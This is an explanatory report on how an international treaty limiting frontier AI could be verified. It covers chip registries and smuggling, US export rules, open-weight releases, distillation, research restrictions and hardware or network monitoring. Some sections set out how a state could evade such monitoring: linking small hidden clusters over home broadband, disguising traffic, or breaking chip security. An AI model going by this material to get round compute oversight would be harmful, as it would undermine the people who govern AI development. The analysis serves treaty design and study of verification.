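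Belfield worries less about old chips because developers must keep buying the newest ones to stay at the frontier, so a country cut off from supply soon falls behind. This reasoning holds only if the frontier keeps advancing. Under a treaty that holds it at a common ceiling, a five-year-old chip remains good enough to break the rules.

In the plan by Scher and colleagues, each government would begin by searching its own territory for clusters above the 16-chip limit. It would require owners to report them, and compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers. If the two did not match, investigators could inspect the site, interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, or pose as buyers on the black market. Governments could also pay owners to hand over chips.

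Other members would then have to check that the search was honest. They could examine samples of the sales records, encourage whistleblowers, look for large sites by satellite and study electricity use. Aluminium smelters draw about as much power as big data centres, so the plan suggests inspecting all of them in case one hides a cluster. If members were still suspicious, they could ask for a challenge inspection.

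Smaller clusters are harder to find but take longer to train a model, so the plan starts with the largest ones. The training times below assume that each chip runs at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target date for registration | What an outside observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
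| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site with heavy power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Day 1 | Industrial cooling on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 | Rooftop chillers like a hotel's or a hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

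These dates are hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives members 120 days to locate and gather every covered cluster. If the smallest clusters take two years, as the drafters expect, many governments would be in breach after four months.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence suggests that the search would find big sites but miss small ones. Epoch AI's public data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but identify the buildings for only 15%. The data cover only large sites, so a fuller search would find more. In another test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the ceiling in about a day or less.

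Intelligence agencies may do better than researchers who rely on public data. The search also gets easier if the registry of new chips works, because no new chips can then reach a hidden site and the old ones there will gradually wear out. For the first few years, though, each side would have real doubts about what the other had kept.

### The rule that ranked every country

The United States came closest to rationing chips worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control it issued in January 2025 and withdrew that May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, which could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier contained China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places, mostly countries under American arms embargoes, whose orders were almost certain to be refused. The middle tier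 contained more than 100 countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

Each middle-tier country had a cap that ran to the end of 2027. The rule measured it in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. The cap was 790 million, and an H100 scores 15,832:

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832}\approx 49{,}900$$

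Brazil's ordinary buyers would therefore have shared a cap of about 50,000 H100s, equal to 0.3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An agreement with Washington on security and export rules could have doubled the cap. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, would not have counted towards it. A Brazilian company that met American security standards could have applied for its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. An American cloud company with approved status could have placed up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in Brazil. For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents, that would have been 140,000, nearly three times the cap for all of Brazil's ordinary buyers.

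Under the basic cap, Brazil could have trained a serious model by the standards of 2025. Running for 100 days at 40% of their standard training speed, 50,000 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, eight times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Brazil would have struggled to keep up afterwards, as leading developers moved to clusters several times that size.

The Trump administration announced the withdrawal two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status. Nvidia had lobbied against it. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier, and Poland was among those that complained. Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week to announce chip deals with Saudi Arabia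 and the Emirates, both middle-tier countries.

The United States never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether the caps would have held. A treaty might succeed where the rule failed, because the countries the rule ranked had no say in it and got little in return. But many of them objected to the ranking itself, and a two-tier treaty would have to persuade them to accept one.

### How chips leak

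Chip smuggling has to be estimated indirectly. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally, and Epoch AI's later median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents falls within that range. Another approach starts from total production and subtracts the chips with known owners. This leaves 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly 1 million unaccounted for. That figure is closer to an upper limit on hidden chips than an estimate of smuggling, because it includes chips that small companies bought legally.

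Either way, the problem has outgrown Belfield's description of it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion "relatively small and insignificant".

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes front companies, false labels and transit through Southeast Asia. In a Florida case from November 2025, prosecutors said the defendants used a company registered as an estate agency to send 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, the owner of a Houston company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Workers in that network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Both amounts are small beside the estimated total of 660,000, so either investigators have caught few of the smugglers or the larger cases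 have not yet reached court.

Other buyers had less need to hide who they were. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found purchases by institutions that American rules were meant to cut off. CBS News, in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), identified two Chinese-owned customers in California. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a control that applies at the border may not cover it.

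The most prominent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware. According to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the site with Singaporean officials that June. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Based on the figures in Scher and colleagues' plan, even 16 H100s could train a model to the treaty's ceiling in the time the investigation took.

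By then the case had become a scandal. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) that Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after revelations of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of being a Chinese agent. Beijing denied that she was a spy, and Megaspeed said that it took its duties under American export law "extremely seriously". Trump urged Nvidia to bring Huang back, and he returned on 23 November. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling. Nobody has shown that the affair led to chips being diverted.

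The case still matters for treaty design. Belfield's registry would depend on reports from chip companies, most importantly Nvidia, which earns money on every sale, including sales to buyers who turn out to be fronts. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, had already reported in October that American officials saw gaps in the company's checks on its customers. A chain of custody would give Nvidia a stronger reason to check them, but only if the penalties were larger than the profits. Inspectors at the factory would also let a treaty body count the chips itself and compare its count with the company's.

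### American rules in December 2026

The United States now sells China some advanced chips and tries to stop it from getting more by other routes. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell China less advanced chips in return for 15% of the revenue. *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (Chatham House, 2025) called the logic highly questionable, because the controls had been justified by national security, not by raising money. The case-by-case review of H200 sales followed in January 2026.

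That review has not always been thorough. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist. A treaty that supplied chips only to approved sites would need officials to visit those sites.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, a week after Huang resigned. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers buyers there unusually likely to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restricts overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing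 power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in American export law.

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule but again leaves countries in roughly three groups: those under embargo, those that need a licence and those that mostly do not. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule also restores older licence requirements for a longer list of countries, including the Gulf states. The national caps are gone, but Brazil is still in the middle group, and an American company can still get chips into Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can.

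The rule also tightens control at the foundry. In 2024 researchers found TSMC-made processors inside Huawei's AI chips, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A Chinese design firm, Sophgo, had apparently placed the order. American law now presumes that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless the foundry can show otherwise, and the November rule gives it fewer ways to do so. A treaty would share the weakness that the Sophgo order exposed, because inspectors can count every chip at a plant without knowing who the real customer is.

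### When China could supply other countries

China is the only plausible alternative supplier of AI chips for countries that a treaty excludes. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But, as it points out, Chinese factories are held back because they have no EUV machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

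Mills reports that Chinese companies had 41% of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Chinese chipmakers are gaining share in a home market that foreign rivals cannot fully enter, but they still produce little by world standards.

Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to have many chips to spare for export this decade. If Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, Huawei would make 400,000, or 4% as many, and Chinese developers already complain of shortages. Large exports would slow China's own AI companies. A domestic EUV machine could change that, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that China's prototype had not yet made a working chip and that people close to the project thought 2030 a realistic target. Even then, factories would need time to reach high output.

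A country that only wants to exceed a treaty's ceiling needs far fewer chips than one trying to compete with American companies. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of that hypothetical Huawei output, it could match GPT-4's training compute in just over three weeks. Small exports like this are already conceivable. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, and the government disowned the statement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington.

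Whether China breaks the chokepoint in the next few years therefore depends more on its government than on its engineers. If China helped to found the treaty, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would monitor its chip plants like any others, and excluded countries would have no major supplier left. If Belfield's agreement started without China, China could offer modest numbers of chips to governments that the United States had refused, and would have a political reason to do so even while its own companies were short of them.

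## Controlling models, research and remote access

Even a perfect chip embargo would leave other routes to frontier AI: stolen or published weights, distillation, published research, and chips or models rented over the internet. Chip controls still help a little, because a stolen model needs hardware to run, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Stolen weights

Treaty members could require their AI companies to guard model weights and could promise not to steal them from each other. The security requirement would probably protect weights more than the promise, since states rarely give up spying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests tighter company security, rules on releasing weights and explicit company policies against proliferation. Scher, who also worked on the treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute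 (MIRI), concedes that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

Theft would be a bigger problem under a two-tier treaty, because the leaders would keep building better models for others to steal. Under a common limit, thieves would target older models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and the draft would let people keep using them.

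The draft does limit how far anyone could improve an old model, whether they bought, downloaded or stole it, by capping post-training (further training of a finished model) at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This cap is hard to enforce because, under the draft's own assumptions, 16 H100s, the largest cluster an owner could keep unmonitored, would reach it in about 73 days. The same cluster would take two years to reach the main ceiling.

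### Who publishes open-weight models, and how good they are

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists seven key releases between June 2025 and July 2026. Six came from the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish their weights. In the United States, Meta and Nvidia do too, and Amazon released a large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

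Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many models. Its figures leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate open models' share of the whole market.

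*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, a worldwide ban on new releases that day would have left everyone with an open model as good as the best closed model on sale at the start of September.

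Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Half a year is a fair estimate for the skills that worry governments most.

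In August 2025, Epoch AI found that small models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier. No treaty design tries to count the gaming computers that could run these small models.

### Why a release is final

Every download of a model is a complete copy. A government can order a website to remove the weights, but it cannot recall the copies people have already saved. The developer also loses most of its control over how people use the model. According to Liu (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the safeguards it runs on its own servers are not included with the weights.

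Anyone could see that a company had broken a ban on publishing model weights, but by then inspectors could only punish the company, not undo the release. The ban would therefore have to prevent every release in every country with a capable developer, including leaks by employees, who can publish weights anonymously.

The article on training in the draft by Scher and colleagues has no rule against publishing weights, and relies instead on preventing anyone from training a dangerous model. A two-tier treaty would need such a rule, because a single release by one of the leaders would give every other country the capability it had promised not to acquire.

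### For and against open release

Supporters of open release value the independence it gives users. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on a phone without a signal. Users can keep their data on their own computers, and no foreign company or government can switch the model off, which is why open models appeal to middle powers. Open models are also cheap. In August 2026 the best one scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of the price.

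Open weights also let outside researchers examine a model directly instead of trusting the developer's account, and they spread power more widely. This partly answers the objection that a non-proliferation treaty would leave the strongest AI in very few hands. But open weights spread less knowledge than the word "open" implies. None of the 16 notable releases Mozilla checked included a full account of how its training data was put together, so a recipient could run and modify the model but would struggle to build its successor.

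The argument against release is that criminals get the same independence. They can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and no provider is watching what they ask it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by working backwards from its security fixes, which Firefox's developers publish in the source code before users receive the update. The attacks needed a single click from the victim. GLM-5.3 succeeded against six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 per version.

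Attackers could also misuse a closed model, and by the time an open-weight model is released, defenders have had access to better closed ones for months. In cybersecurity, this lag gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but only if developers ship the repairs quickly and users install them. No equivalent repair exists for a biological weapon, so the case for restricting release is stronger there. A treaty might do better to ban the release of models that fail specific biology tests than to ban open weights altogether.

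### What a ban would ask of China

China would give up more than the United States under a treaty that restricted open models. American companies earn most of their AI revenue by selling access to closed models, while USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a US congressional commission, describes open development as the organising principle of Chinese AI. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the policy to scarcity, because open release helps offset China's shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers a common model to design for.

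President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

There are signs that China might accept some limits. That same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign use of their best models. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry considered simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones, whether open or closed. Cheung and Wang expect three tiers, with basic models released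 freely, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept inside China. The last tier would be hard to combine with open weights, because anyone in China who could download a model could also send it abroad.

DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. Under the policy, the company compares each new model with existing ones in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It tests the model without the safeguards that protect its online service.

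| Level | How the new model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below the company's red lines |

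A treaty could adopt this method, but the levels change over time. Each time a company publishes a stronger model, the L1 standard rises for all the others. To hold open models at a fixed level, a treaty would have to use a fixed date for the comparison. DeepSeek's commitment is also uncertain. The policy was gone from the company's website a day after it appeared, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

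The United States has not restricted its own publishers either. In August 2026 the White House drew up a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the scheme left out American open-weight models. The administration was more interested in Chinese ones, and Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported that it was considering a ban on them despite objections from Nvidia and other companies. By November it was considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A ban on Chinese models in the United States would protect American companies' sales but would not stop the models from spreading elsewhere. China would be unlikely to agree to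 stop publishing models while Amazon and Nvidia continued to publish theirs.

### Copying a model through its answers

A treaty could forbid developers to distil another company's model without permission, and could require companies that sell access to watch for customers who try. Anthropic already watches for this. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that in October 2026 the company accused unnamed customers of sending huge numbers of requests to collect Claude's step-by-step reasoning. In response, it stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had made the reasoning easier to extract, and separated its older models from its newer ones.

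Such measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but a determined developer can spread its requests across many accounts that each look normal. Distillation is also difficult to prove afterwards. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusation against Moonshot AI and said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

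Inspectors could look for evidence in the training data. Under the MIRI draft, developers would have to submit all their code and data for approval before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text the data may contain, or which models may produce it. But inspectors would need to prove that a developer used the data it declared, and the existing methods for doing so are not ready. Developers also train on their own models' output, and inspectors may not be able to tell from the text alone which model produced it.

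A mutual ban on distillation might be easier to negotiate than a ban on open release. Chinese officials have discussed tougher criminal penalties for people who distil Chinese models, so both governments now have models they want to protect. The ban would not bind developers in countries outside the treaty, and it could not protect open-weight models, because anyone can run them privately and collect their answers.

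### Renting chips and models from abroad

The MIRI draft bars members from selling AI chips to non-parties but does not by itself stop non-parties from renting chips in member countries. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues call this acceptable because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. They add that members could also ban non-parties from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet.

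Suppose Brazil stayed out of the treaty and a company in São Paulo rented chips in Texas. Under monitored rental, it could run existing models and do small training runs freely. For a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, it would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it could not train at all. A Texan company would face the same limits. The inspectors would not need to know who the customer really was, because the rules would depend on what the chips were doing.

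A ban on renting chips to non-parties would depend entirely on the customer's identity, so cloud companies would have to find out who was behind each account. Smugglers already use front companies to buy chips, and those companies could rent them just as easily. The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies faces the same problem. If the monitoring worked, a rental ban would add little safety, but it would give countries another reason to join.

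Banning non-parties from using models would be the harshest option and the hardest to enforce. Providers would have to screen individual users, including people who disguised their location or borrowed an account. There is now a legal precedent, since the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic model families in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to access as well as to the models themselves. The department could do this with a letter to one company, but a treaty would need every provider in every member country to comply. Customers they turned away could switch to an open-weight model a few months behind.

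### Restricting research

A compute ceiling gets weaker as researchers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict the research itself, while admitting that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which could avoid inspection;
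- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. The treaty's technical body would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which scientists could do under supervision, and prohibited research. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so a university in a member state could not teach it to any student, foreign or domestic. Scientists in countries outside the treaty could legally continue such research, but without help from colleagues in member countries.

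Scher asks how governments could check that others were respecting the line, but leaves open where it should fall. The paper lists 28 possible measures, some of which Scher thinks may be undesirable. Three are meant to keep the ingredients of AI research from spreading.

A treaty could try to prevent developers from building models that can do AI research on their own. For example, it might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of research ability. But no test can yet prove that a model lacks a skill, and the rule would not affect models that people already have. A treaty could also try to stop research-capable models from spreading, using the same security and release rules as for other model weights. A third option is to keep today's best algorithms and training data secret, so that outsiders would have to rely on what the open-source community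 knew, which Scher thinks might be several months behind the frontier. Scher expects this to delay a secret project at first but not to give lasting assurance, because an important method can be simple enough for an employee to remember and pass on.

### Watching the researchers

Monitoring people is more practical if few of them matter. Scher and colleagues collect estimates for several groups:

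| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom one Amazon research head would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate based on the 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six models, with an allowance for companies that do not publish such lists. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, and guesses that a credible ban would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most scientists obey the law and investors would leave.

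Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had done restricted work or were working in related fields. They would also track these researchers' employment and station auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI companies. A gentler precedent for tracking experts is an international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

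Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to discover secret projects. The draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

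For organisations that had declared themselves, Scher favours AI tools that would read their code, flag prohibited work and call in human inspectors only when necessary. Inspectors would also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods, because a team that secretly discovered one on a small hidden cluster would probably want a larger, monitored cluster to make full use of it. Scher also suggests more intrusive measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, though scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

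### The objections

The draft would make it a crime to publish some ideas. The closest American precedent is the rule that information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. It is unclear whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. The United States also restricted exports of encryption software as a weapon until 1996, but strong encryption still spread around the world.

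Governments could also abuse the monitoring. Scher warns of political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The draft would let a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but few people would report a secret state project in front of their own government's officials. Confidential reporting channels would help, though a scientist in an authoritarian country would take a serious risk by using one.

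The boundary between general and specific research is also unclear. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation, which the draft would probably have classed as a specific use. The ban on better chipmaking would be hard to limit to AI, because improvements in making AI chips also lead to better phones and laptops. TSMC and ASML would have to give up much of their business of improving each generation of chips.

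Much of the research is also too small to detect. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of the advances with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. The other advances needed more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a secret team could continue its research but would progress more slowly than an AI company does today.

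Scher expects AI systems to do much of this research, and possibly all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find. A secret project could then need little more than chips and a capable model, so inspectors would have few scientists to interview.

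## Checking how chips are used

Inspectors who have found a country's AI chips still need to establish whether the chips are training a model or running one, and how large any training run is. The same hardware can run an existing model for customers or train a new one that the treaty bans.

Treaty members consent to inspection, so inspectors can put instruments, cameras and people inside their data centres. Countries that haven't joined have given no such consent, so others can watch them only from outside.

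*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that inspectors must confirm about a member state: the work it declared really happened, that work obeyed the rules, the same chips did no other large job, and the state has no other large group of chips. A state that cheats will violate whichever condition is hardest to check, so excellent instruments inside declared data centres achieve little if it can hide chips elsewhere.

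### How much computing sixteen chips can do

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring of training runs from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and bans those above 10<sup>24</sup>. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites supports these rules, because it should make a banned run too slow to be worth attempting in secret.

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Developers usually get much less than the top speed out of their chips, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. The time that 16 chips need to reach the monitored range is then

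$$\frac{10^{22}}{16\times 10^{15}\times 0.4}\approx 1.6\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 18 days. Reaching the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes 100 times as long, about five years.

The result depends on the number format. An H100 works roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. That cuts the times to nine days and two and a half years. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% use, which gives 7.3 days and two years. Their draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer cannot count it as half.

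More chips shorten the time in proportion. With 16-bit numbers and 40% use, 1,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

A higher ceiling would make the inspectors' job much easier. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. To reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, 16 chips would need about 5,000 years and 10,000 chips would need eight. Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips, so inspectors could largely ignore anything smaller. But that ceiling would have allowed GPT-5, which took an estimated 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The MIRI draft restricts far more, so its inspectors also have to look for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

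### Splitting a run between small sites

A developer could also stay under the 16-chip limit at each site and link several sites over the internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average them. Because they communicate only occasionally, an ordinary broadband connection is enough.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models how far this could go in about two years with connections of 100 megabits a second. Rahman works at MIRI, which published the draft treaty, so the critique is internal. Linking sites wastes some computing because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small one for longer than is efficient. The last column accounts for both problems.

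| Sites, each with about 16 H100-equivalents | Cost of hardware | Compute after losses from linking (FLOP) | Compute after also allowing for the small model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 34 | $31 million | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 101 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 625 | $441 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
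| 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

Two small sites are enough to break the treaty, and many companies could afford them. Going much further is very expensive, because cost rises more than 2,000-fold from the first row to the last while effective compute rises only 16-fold. With $3.8 billion and about 75,000 hidden chips, a cheat could train a model on roughly the scale of GPT-4. The last column penalizes overtraining a little too heavily, since developers often overtrain small models on purpose to make them cheap to run, but the pattern would hold anyway.

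The figures for two sites are also the most reliable. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about half the ceiling. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the figures for hundreds or thousands of sites are long extrapolations.

Linking two sites would already be illegal under the MIRI draft, which treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but the link would be hard to detect. Rahman calculates that each site could send less than 40 megabits a second, below the average upload speed of an American home, and disguise the pattern. Rahman therefore dismisses internet monitoring and has more confidence in chip tracking, whistleblowers and a limit on memory. The draft sets such a limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. This would rule out the set-ups in the table that rely on chips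 with extra memory. But the two-site version uses ordinary H100s and is exactly at the limit, so the limit would have to drop to the memory of about 8 H100s to make much difference there.

### Records kept by the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Each could in principle be enough on its own.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chip. One of these, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software. That software could sign a record of the code and data used in every job and the model produced. This record would give inspectors more detailed evidence than any other layer would.

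A state could defeat these checks by breaking the chip's security, and chip security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The United States and China would also have to trust chips that the other side, or its suppliers, had designed and built.

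Nvidia's H100 already has some of these features, and Huawei has announced or built its own version. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates their use for checking workloads as still needing research and development.

### Taps on the network

In the second layer, inspectors attach separate devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. If the operator declares that a cluster is answering questions, but the data look like those of a training run, the declaration is false. Inspectors could fit these devices to existing data centres and choose a simple, secure design.

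The best place for a tap is between individual chips, where it would capture nearly all the traffic. Manufacturers often build the communication hardware into the same package as the chip, so adding a tap there would require a redesign. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss whatever happens inside a server.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap at the edge of the data centre that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors keep only the fingerprints. Later they can pick some at random and require the operator to supply the original data at a secure facility, where a rerun shows whether it came from the declared model. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at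 least one misreported record.

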